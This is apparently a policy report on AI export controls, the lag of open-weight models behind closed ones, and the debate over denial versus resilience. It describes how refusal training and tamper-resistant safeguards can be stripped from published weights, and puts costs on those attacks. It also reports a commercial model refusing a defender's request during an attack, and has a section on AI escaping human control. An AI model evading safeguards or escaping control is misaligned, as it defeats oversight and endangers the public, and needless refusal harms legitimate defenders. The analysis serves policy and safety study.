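| McGuire, high case | the same | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | the same | under 4% in 2026, about 1% through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese memory |
| Hudson Institute | Huawei's output as a share of US output | 1–2% in 2026 |
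| Epoch AI | China's share of AI computing power since 2022 | about 10%, compared with 72% for the US |

China's share of existing computing power is larger than these production figures suggest because it also has imported chips. All the figures compare specifications on paper, and Nvidia's better software probably makes the real gap wider. China also has chipmakers other than Huawei, so Huawei's output somewhat understates what China can make.

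Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about China and expects that foreign constraints will no longer hold back its AI chips by 2027 or 2028. It cites Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips, which grew almost fourteenfold in just over two years, to $4.73 billion. But much of that growth came from stockpiled foreign parts that are now running out, so it is weak evidence of how fast Huawei can grow without them. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as China made that year, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

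### The gap between models

From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the lag varying between four and 14 months, according to Epoch AI. It combines many test results into one index and measures how long a Chinese model takes to match an earlier American score. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This newer figure doesn't compare countries, but several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so it suggests that the Chinese lag has not grown much.

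Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). It measured performance and found that the best American model was 2.7% ahead in March. The two results are compatible, since a small difference in scores can take months to make up.

The lag in months also depends on how it is calculated. As scaling01 points out, companies release models at intervals, so there is rarely an American model with exactly the same score as a Chinese one. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The Chinese model beats the January model eight months after that model's release, but still trails the July model after two months. If American ability grew steadily, it passed 105 in April, so the lag is five months. All these measurements also leave out models that companies have not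 released to the public, such as Mythos Preview in April, so the American lead has at times been larger than they show.

A large gap in computing power can produce a fairly short lag because the supply of chips grows and training methods improve quickly. McGuire estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grows by a factor of 4.2 each year. Suppose that better methods also cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. A company with a tenth of its rival's computing power would then match the rival's current model in about 11 months, though the rival would have a better model by then.

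### How much time the controls have gained

The seven-month lag is not the time gained. Chinese companies might have been behind even if they could have bought every chip they wanted, because American companies had a head start and more money. If American progress had been the same either way, then:

time gained = lag with the controls − lag without them

Nobody can observe how far China would lag behind the United States without the controls. If the lag would have been four months instead of seven, the controls have gained three months. The controls may also have sped up American companies by leaving more chips for them, which would increase the American lead without delaying China.

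A proper estimate would have to start with how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, and how many of those they would have used for training. It would then have to work out how much sooner the extra computing power would have produced each model, and take account of everything that Chinese companies did to make up for the shortage, such as renting chips, smuggling them and copying answers from American models. The last step can use the same kind of formula as for distillation. If the controls cut a company's computing power by a factor of k, its computing power grows by a factor of g each year, and better methods reduce what it needs by a factor of a each year, then:

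delay in years = ln k / ln(g × a)

The table assumes that a is 3.

| Without the controls, the company would have | Computing power grows 4.2-fold a year | Computing power doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| twice as much computing power | 3 months | 5 months |
| four times as much | 7 months | 9 months |
| ten times as much | 11 months | 15 months |

McGuire notes that China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If China had kept a similar share of the world's AI computing power, it would have two to two and a half times its current 10%, and the controls have delayed it by about three to six months. This estimate is very rough because American companies have greatly increased their spending since 2022, and Chinese companies might not have kept up. The 10% also excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the shortage may be less severe than it looks.

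Beijing has also caused part of the shortage by holding back H200s, for which Chinese companies had placed large orders. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. In December 2025, McGuire thought China was almost certainly refusing the weaker H20 as a negotiating tactic. That explanation is less convincing now that China has also held back the much better H200. American rules caused this part of the delay only if they persuaded Beijing to stop relying on American chips.

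### Costs and replies

American companies lose sales because of the controls. Huang told a podcaster in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In 2026, though, chips were scarce enough that Nvidia could sell new production elsewhere. The Institute for Progress calculated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of the newer B200, which uses the same memory, so the United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. The scarcity argument does not apply to chips already made, and it will no longer hold if supply catches up with demand.

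The controls may also help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Epoch AI. James reported that domestic chips dominated the market by August 2026. Supporters of the controls can reply that Huawei already sells every chip it can make, and that shortages of memory and machines limit its sales. Beijing has also shown that it will keep American chips out even when Washington allows them, so lifting the controls might not restore Nvidia's share. But the controls have given China a reason to build a complete chip industry sooner than it otherwise would have. If China can make advanced chips without foreign help earlier as a result, it could recover in the 2030s some of the time it lost in the 2020s.

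Companies that are short of chips also learn to do more with fewer. SemiAnalysis describes how Chinese companies have learned to serve more users with the same hardware, and CSIS expects China to look for methods that make the controls less relevant. But rivals can copy these methods once they become known, and a company with ten times as many chips can then get ten times the benefit. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that its main constraint is computing power, which suggests that efficiency has not made up for the shortage.

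Finally, the controls may make it harder for the two countries to agree on anything else, including limits on dangerous AI. Because the United States is deliberately holding China back, China may see any proposal to limit AI as an attempt to keep it behind. China also responded to American restrictions by cutting off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to restore those exports. The controls may have given Washington something to trade, but each concession gives up some of the delay.

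### What a lead of some months is worth

Whether the delay justifies these costs depends on what happens during it. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argues that strict controls made sense if superintelligence, or AI that far surpasses people at all intellectual tasks, was only a few years away. Delaying China would then have let American companies get there first and gain a permanent advantage. If superintelligence is far off, a lead of several months will be gained and lost many times before it matters, while American companies lose a large market. Brookings judged that progress had stalled and therefore favored loosening the controls.

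The conditional part of this argument is sound, but models' later achievements in software security and cryptography have made its premise of a wall in AI progress outdated. Forecast timelines have also become much shorter. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil is more skeptical, and gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published that month as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. But he still saw about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029. With so much at stake, even that chance is enough to make a lead through 2028 valuable.

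If China caught up seven months later, the American lead would have achieved little unless something irreversible had happened in between or American companies had used the time, for example to test their models more thoroughly than they would dare to with a rival close behind. Even if China's models were equally good, the gap in computing power could still matter, because a country with a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies.

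The forecasts also affect which controls are worth most. If the decisive years are 2027 and 2028, new restrictions on chipmaking machines will come too late to matter much, and the United States would gain more by stopping the smuggling of existing chips and remote access to them. If those years are closer to 2040, today's H200s will be long obsolete, and how soon China can make its own advanced chips will matter instead. The controls on machines delay that, but the policy as a whole gives China more reason to pursue it.

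## Open-weight models and the end of the delay

Export controls slow companies that want to train models, while classifiers, weight security and measures against distillation slow people who want to misuse or copy a closed model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, including people who could never have trained or stolen it. Safeguards on closed models then no longer delay access to any ability the open model also has.

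### What a developer gives up

Publishing a model's weights affects the developer's safeguards in the same way as having the weights stolen, except that anyone can get a copy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer can no longer screen requests, ban users, repair its safeguards or withdraw the model. The published weights still include the effects of refusal training, but anyone who has them can often undo it easily.

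Z.ai tried to gain time before giving up these options. On August 14, 2026, it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that selected security partners tested the model in the meantime. The weights therefore came out around August 28, about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Two weeks is less than half the time Anthropic plans to give maintainers to fix a single serious flaw.

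By October, outsiders had some idea of what attackers could do with the model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release.

### How long the lag is

Analysts measure this lag much as Epoch AI measures China's, by counting the months from when a closed model first reached a score to the release of an open model that matched it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used there, which GPT-5.4 had done 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model on the list, Fable 5, already scored 60, so an open model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable than the best closed one. Epoch AI's average lag of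 four months for 2026 amounts to 8 points on its own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI measured the lag in hacking ability in two ways. It first gave models five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, some suited to a novice with some technical background and others hard enough to need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI then had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step operation that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gave this result less weight because it had few such networks.

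*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared the same model with American ones in mathematics, science, software and hacking. The table converts its comparisons into months.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | General ability, from outside data | 4–8 months |
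| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI also said that open models had been six to ten months behind in hacking through most of 2025, so by its own measure the lag has shrunk. Epoch AI's general figures don't show the same trend.

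### Why the general lag can mislead

A company that restricts access to a dangerous ability needs to know how soon an open model will have that ability. The general lag is a poor guide and can be too long or too short. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in hacking is two to three months longer than its estimate of the general lag. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was about two months closer to the American models in hacking than overall.

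Part of the problem is that developers can prepare for public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and estimates that open models are four to six months behind on the nine public tests but eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, knowingly or not, or favored methods that happen to raise those scores. CAISI saw a similar pattern. On a public set of competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 99% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a software test that CAISI has never published, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. If public tests make open models look closer to closed ones than they are, safeguards on closed models gain more time than the usual rankings imply.

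Developers can also shorten the lag for one dangerous skill by concentrating on it. Zhipu, which made GLM-5.3, had sought hacking skills to copy. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built attacks on Chrome about as often as Mythos Preview did, less than five months after Anthropic announced that model. On Epoch AI's broader measure of hacking, GLM-5.3 only reached the level that closed models had in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. If the six-to-seven-month lag holds, an open model would match Mythos Preview on that measure in October or November 2026. Anthropic's head start for defenders may therefore have ended in August for attacks on browsers, and may end some months later for other kinds of hacking.

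A lag measured during steady progress may also fail to predict how soon open models will match a sudden jump. AISI considered the April releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and warned that it could not tell from its own figures when open models would match them. Open models were improving quickly by the summer. On a test of building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights the company planned to publish at the end of July, scored 32%, according to CAISI.

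Biology is even harder to measure, because many tests check what a model knows and not whether it can guide someone through laboratory work. The knowledge scores can also be inflated. On one widely used multiple-choice test with four options per question, always picking the longest answer gets 46% right.

### A model that refused nothing

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested how readily GLM-5.2 would help with dangerous work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and refused none of them. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it, so any comparison of its hacking ability with GLM-5.2's must rest on partial results or other data.

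The same model refused none of SaferAI's tasks, but CAISI's tests show that this result doesn't hold for all harmful requests. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step with no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models and less often than other Chinese ones.

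The difference hardly matters to a determined adversary. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on misuse because it tested only prompting, and someone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether. The refusals mostly affect people who use the model without modifying it, who probably include many of the curious and impatient.

### Safeguards built to survive release

Some researchers have tried to make dangerous knowledge hard to recover even for someone who has a model's weights and can train it further. Most early methods changed the model after its main training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reviewed this work and concluded that an attacker could consistently undo such methods within several hundred steps of further training. A step is one update of the weights based on a batch of text.

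One such method was presented as tamper-resistant, but separate studies by Qi and colleagues and Che and colleagues found that it held up poorly under further training and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. The second finding casts doubt on some of the original success, because a model that does worse at everything will also do worse on dangerous questions. More generally, a developer tests such methods against attacks it chooses, but an attacker can keep changing the data, the settings and the number of steps until something works.

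O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, after removing documents about dangerous biology. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in some versions a small classifier then selected which of them to discard. The stricter version dropped every document with two or more keywords, about 8% to 9% of the total. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the targeted biology, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

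The team then trained the filtered models on the kind of text it had removed, as an attacker would. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't give them the missing knowledge either. The same harmless training quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the best earlier methods, which scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous material. If circuit breaking were a model's only protection, a company could therefore remove it by accident while adapting the model to its own business.

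The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. If renting each chip costs $3 an hour, that is about $100. The next table puts the results in these terms, assuming that each step takes equally long and that "several hundred" means 500.

| Safeguard | What the attacker did | Computing cost at this model size |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods, applied after training | 500 steps of further training succeeded | about $5 |
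| Filtered training data | 10,000 steps still met substantial resistance | more than $100 |
| Filtered training data | Supplied the information in the prompt, which succeeded | almost nothing |

The filter raised the computation needed for retraining at least twentyfold, but from a very low base. If the cost grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the same attack on a model the size of GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion, would cost a little under $5,000. The team did not test whether the protection carries over to models that large, or how many more steps it would take to overcome it. An attacker would also need suitable texts. The team used a ready-made set of about 24,000 documents, and a novice might find it harder to assemble such a set than to raise the money.

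The last row of the table shows the more serious weakness. When the team gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model could use it as well as any other model. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination the team tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The team points out that if a model can find the dangerous information with a search tool, a person could find it too, so the model may add little. That argument is reassuring about isolated facts, but less so about a project where someone needs a capable model to combine many documents and explain what went wrong in the laboratory.

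Teaching the models false biology worked less well than leaving the subject out. The team mixed altered documents into the training data to make the real facts harder to learn later. The resulting models often scored higher on the dangerous questions. Filtering may work better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful model, but much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

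Filtering has an advantage for companies that keep their weights closed that open developers can't share. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, then connect it to a specialist database only for users it trusts. Vetted biologists would get full help, but someone who stole the weights would not get the database.

More recent tools help well-meaning operators more than they hinder attackers. In the summer of 2026, the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images using rules written in plain language. A business that offers an open model to customers can add the classifier to its service, but someone who wants to misuse the model will leave it out. In July, AISI still judged that no current approach guarantees the safety of open-weight models, though it thought several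 methods together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

### The price of keeping weights closed

If developers kept the weights of all capable models to themselves, much safety research would suffer. One AISI team's work partly depends on access to weights. The study of data filtering required training and retraining whole models, and the researchers published the models so that others could examine how the missing data had changed them.

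Businesses would also lose options. A bank that can't accept Anthropic's 30-day record-keeping can run an open model on its own computers and send nothing to the developer. The developer also can't change or retire the bank's copy. Open models are cheaper too, for attackers as well as businesses. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

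Customers of closed models benefit from competition with open models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. That competition gives both OpenAI and Anthropic a commercial reason to warn about open models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave such a warning three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

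The best evidence for defensive use of open-weight models comes from Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models. In July 2026, it used GLM-5.2 to fight off an attacker after a leading commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Closed developers can reduce this problem by loosening safeguards for vetted defenders, but a company already under attack may not have time to apply.

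Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos considers that overstated, The Next Web reports, because hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. Papadatos has the stronger case about hospitals, since few of them have staff who could set up such a model during an attack, whereas Hugging Face employs some of the people best able to do it. But Hugging Face's experience shows that strict safeguards on closed models can leave defenders without help when they most need it, and that an open model can provide that help.

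A developer that withholds its weights gives up the benefits of releasing them, whether or not other developers withhold theirs. The delay lasts only until another developer publishes a similar model, so withholding is worth most for the first model with a dangerous ability and very little for the fifth. No government rule determines who releases such a model first. The White House's framework for testing leading models reportedly does not cover open-weight models so far, and Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

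Developers can delay publishing weights rather than release them at once or never. Z.ai's two-week delay added little to a lag of four to seven months, but a three-month pause would lengthen it by between 43% and 75%. Researchers and businesses would still get the weights afterwards. The pause would need to cover every developer with a comparable model, since a single early release would end it for all of them.

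## The dispute over delay as a strategy

Some writers on AI policy want governments to permanently keep dangerous abilities from malicious actors. Others want only to slow the spread of these abilities while defenders prepare, and a third group would put most of the effort into preparation. All three groups accept that advanced AI could make some attacks much easier. They disagree about how long a barrier can last, what it takes to maintain, and whether defenders can catch up in the meantime.

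### The case for lasting denial

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear policy. It starts from the premise that AI could give small groups destructive abilities that only states used to have. It also holds that attackers have the advantage over defenders in biology and infrastructure. A new pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure, and the software that runs a power grid may go unpatched for years because the grid cannot be shut down or the software's maker has gone out of business. The paper argues that great powers can deter each other with threats, but terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do.

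They propose three kinds of barrier. Under compute security, sellers would need a license for each high-end chip and would report every resale or move, and chips could shut down if they crossed a border without permission. Information security would protect model weights and research ideas. AI security would include refusal training, filters and identity checks, with looser limits for vetted researchers. Under the proposal, countries would also agree never to release the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

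Hendrycks and colleagues expect chip features to reduce smuggling, not end it, and consider it implausible that companies could keep their weights from a superpower. They aim to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, which is more realistic. But this depends on everyone who has such a model keeping its weights private, because a terrorist group that could never break into Anthropic can still download weights that another developer publishes.

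### Why a fixed ability keeps getting cheaper

Toner accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier and that some people will attempt them, but she rejects trying to keep the necessary AI capabilities from them permanently, because any given capability keeps getting cheaper to develop. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain that chips deliver more computing power per dollar each year, while better methods need less computing power for the same result. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

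*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example for larger models. If better methods cut the computing power needed to a third each year, a model that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. More generally, if the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, the time it takes to fall from N₀ chips to N₁ is:

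years = ln(N₀/N₁) / ln a

Estimates of a vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts it at about 1.6 with data and model size held constant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found a median of about ten, but it describes the method as quite unreliable because it had so little data and the results ranged from two to 400. The highest overall estimate, about 60, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The table applies four of these rates to a model that takes 10,000 chips today. The last column uses eight chips, the number in Toner's example of someone with processors in a basement.

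| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Time until 1,000 chips are enough | Time until 8 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years | 15 years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.5 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10-fold | 1 year | 3.1 years |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months | 1.7 years |

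The last column may be too pessimistic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits depend on scale, so someone with eight chips may gain much less from them than a large company does. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also warns against trusting the specific numbers. But even if the lowest estimate is right, the problem is only postponed. The November 2026 US rule on rented chips applies above the equivalent of about 750 H100s. If the number of chips needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, then in a little over two years a company could train today's 10,000-chip model while staying below that threshold.

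Malicious actors, however, don't have to train a model themselves. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. Once one developer publishes the weights, a government that wants to keep the model's capabilities from terrorists has to control those small clusters too. Falling training costs therefore matter mostly because they increase the number of companies that could publish a dangerous model. The column for 1,000 chips is more worrying than the one for eight because many companies can afford 1,000 chips, and keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists over the long term requires all of them to cooperate.

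### Delay or resilience

Toner would still restrict access to new abilities for a while, to lengthen the adaptation buffer. When Toner questions people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to want much the same thing, which is to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders time. Toner suspects that some of them worry at least as much about AI escaping human control, but talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. Their public arguments then make them seem to favor permanent surveillance, which many of them do not want.

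Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more skeptical of restrictions. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls could at least target enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hard to do without. AI has no such bottleneck, and adversaries can match the best models within months. Governments that insist on keeping AI from adversaries would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps researchers' movement between countries, and Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters where they would stop.

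Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they propose three barriers, and "single chokepoint" is indeed a poor description of their plan. The plan is still brittle, because the barriers mostly block separate routes. An attacker therefore doesn't face their combined delay, and one open route can be enough. Someone who downloads a published model needs neither stolen weights nor a jailbreak, and someone with a good jailbreak needs no chips.

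Kapoor and Narayanan want to put the effort into resilience, or society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They would pay for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These defenses work whether or not the attacker used AI. Their precedent is fuzzers, programs that search software for flaws on a scale no person could match. Fuzzers have been freely available for years, and defenders made better use of them than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

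Kapoor and Narayanan also cite US export controls on encryption software, which the government rolled back after a long fight. Encryption later made online banking possible. But encryption mainly protects people, so the episode is weaker evidence about an ability that mainly helps attackers. They acknowledge that the internet's early years were painful, with 15-year-olds taking down major websites, and that restricting the most advanced models may help in the short run.

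*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what such preparation involves. A society can make a harmful use harder or riskier to attempt, reduce the chance that it succeeds, or limit the damage afterwards. Against attacks on a power grid, for example, countries can cooperate to find and prosecute the attackers, operators can use AI to find and patch flaws, and hospitals can keep backup generators. Society has to forecast the risk, choose responses, carry them out and check whether they worked, then start again as the technology changes. That takes a shared understanding of the danger, institutions with enough money and skilled staff, and often agreement between countries. The paper also recommends releasing models in stages to give society more time for this work, so it treats restriction and resilience as complements.

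### Better models for defenders

Progress in AI makes existing abilities cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, but it also gives the leading developers new abilities, which they call the performance effect. As long as those developers stay ahead, defenders can use the newest models against attackers who have older ones, for instance to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with a weaker model.

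This works only where a better model produces a better defense. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The advantage also shrinks if models approach the best possible performance at a task, because the leaders then have little room to improve while everyone else catches up, though the leaders could still run more copies than their rivals.

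Schneier judges in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that finding and exploiting software flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them, and that many systems can't be patched or never are. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish programs that update often, such as Chrome, from infrastructure that does not. Kapoor and Narayanan's experience with fuzzers probably applies better to the first kind. But GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's security fixes into attacks before users received the fixes, so even frequently updated software is vulnerable for a time.

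Biology is an even harder case. In a 2025 interview with Toner on the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin objected that there may be no good way to adapt to a world where amateurs can create pandemics. Toner replied that the ability will spread anyway, and that severe misuse is less inevitable than people assume. Simple ways to cause mass harm have been publicly known for decades, and as far as Toner knew, nobody had carried out the ones critics brought up. Law enforcement, controls on materials and safeguards on chatbots each stop some attackers.

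This reply shows that denial may fail, but it doesn't show that adaptation will succeed, and in biology both could fail. If both did, a delay would still spare people harm while it lasted, and it would be worth lengthening even if nobody could finish preparing.

### Complacency

A barrier may make defenders feel safe enough to neglect preparations. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that the effort to restrict Anthropic's most capable models diverted money and attention from repairing weak systems. While officials worked on model access, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Stimson Center concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind. In June, it expected an open model with the same risky abilities within a year, and GLM-5.3,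 which came close on some tests, arrived two months later.

The budget cut shows that the government neglected resilience, but it does not show that restricting models caused the neglect. The administration had been reducing CISA's work in other ways too. Restricting a model can also draw attention to the danger, because people have a reason to take it seriously when a company refuses to sell its best product. In June, while Mythos Preview was still restricted, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, called for urgent action on AI-driven threats, so the restriction had evidently not made them complacent. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the call to mean that the agencies no longer believed they could limit powerful hacking abilities to benign actors.

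How complacent people become probably depends on how long they expect the barrier to last. A hospital has a reason to hurry if it expects attackers to have a new tool by spring, but not if it expects the government to keep the tool from them permanently. The objection is therefore stronger against lasting denial than against a short delay that everyone knows will end. Kapoor and Narayanan compare denial to a dam, and warn that a single discovery making training much cheaper could break it. The damage would be greatest if nobody had prepared.

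### Waiting for an attack

People may also understand a danger and still do nothing until it hurts them. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Kapoor and Narayanan think resilience is neglected partly because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict an AI company much more easily.

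This is a serious objection to delay, but it applies equally to resilience, which also requires people to prepare before they are attacked. If nobody prepares, lasting denial looks more attractive because it doesn't depend on hospitals or water companies doing anything, but it is no easier to maintain.

Some defenders do act early. Bernardi and colleagues cite two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding flaws. In December 2026, the NSA pressed operators of sensitive networks to replace vulnerable cryptography without waiting for an attack. In both cases, an agency with its own budget or authority could start the work. Preparation is much slower when thousands of owners have to act, as with medical equipment or water systems. A 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security,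 recommends that the US government use the time before the next dangerous capability to hire technical experts and standardize how it evaluates open models. A government could do both without waiting for the owners to act.

### AI systems that escape control

The argument for adaptation assumes that people are the attackers and AI is their tool. Toner says the argument does not cover AI systems that escape human control. People have long experience of adapting to criminals with better weapons, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

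Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that policymakers should have seen Mythos Preview partly as a loss-of-control risk. If they are right, giving the model only to trusted companies was an incomplete safeguard, because an AI system could escape from a trusted company too. Adaptation can help with a slower version of the problem, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI. Bernardi and colleagues suggest requiring human approval for the most important decisions, auditing AI systems and protecting whistleblowers.

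Barnett, who works at MIRI, wants governments to be able to stop the training of catastrophically dangerous models. They would ban training above a set amount of computing power, move large groups of chips into monitored data centers and verify that rival countries did the same. At first the ban would affect only frontier developers, since only a few huge data centers can train such models. But the limit has to fall as methods improve, by about tenfold every two years if they become three times as efficient each year. Barnett therefore concludes that a halt of more than a few months would also require some restrictions on AI research. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan object to this kind of growing intrusion, though it is easier to justify if the alternative is losing control of AI altogether.

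Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence because they doubt that countries would keep to a voluntary pause. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that threatens to dominate the world or escape control, and hope the threat of sabotage will postpone superintelligence. They don't want the standoff to last for decades, and would use the time to develop ways for countries to inspect each other's projects. They compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, although analysts still disagree about whether Stuxnet gained any time.

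Very fast progress would weaken all of these strategies. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Barnett points out that a ban on large training runs would not stop a model able to do AI research from making training much more efficient, because it could do so without a large new run. Progress like that could bring the yearly fall in training costs closer to the 60-fold estimate than the threefold one. At the 60-fold rate, the number of chips needed to train a given model would drop from 10,000 to 1,000 in about seven months, compared with about two years at the threefold rate, leaving less time to prepare defenses and agree on a new limit.

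## The cases compared by time gained, cost and use

Knowing how much time past barriers gained would settle part of the argument over delay as a strategy, but in most cases nobody has measured it. The table covers ten barriers and marks each figure as measured, estimated or unknown.

| Barrier | Who has to wait | What counts as a breach | Hold time | Easiest remaining route | Time gained | Who pays | Use of the time | Repair after a breach |
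|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
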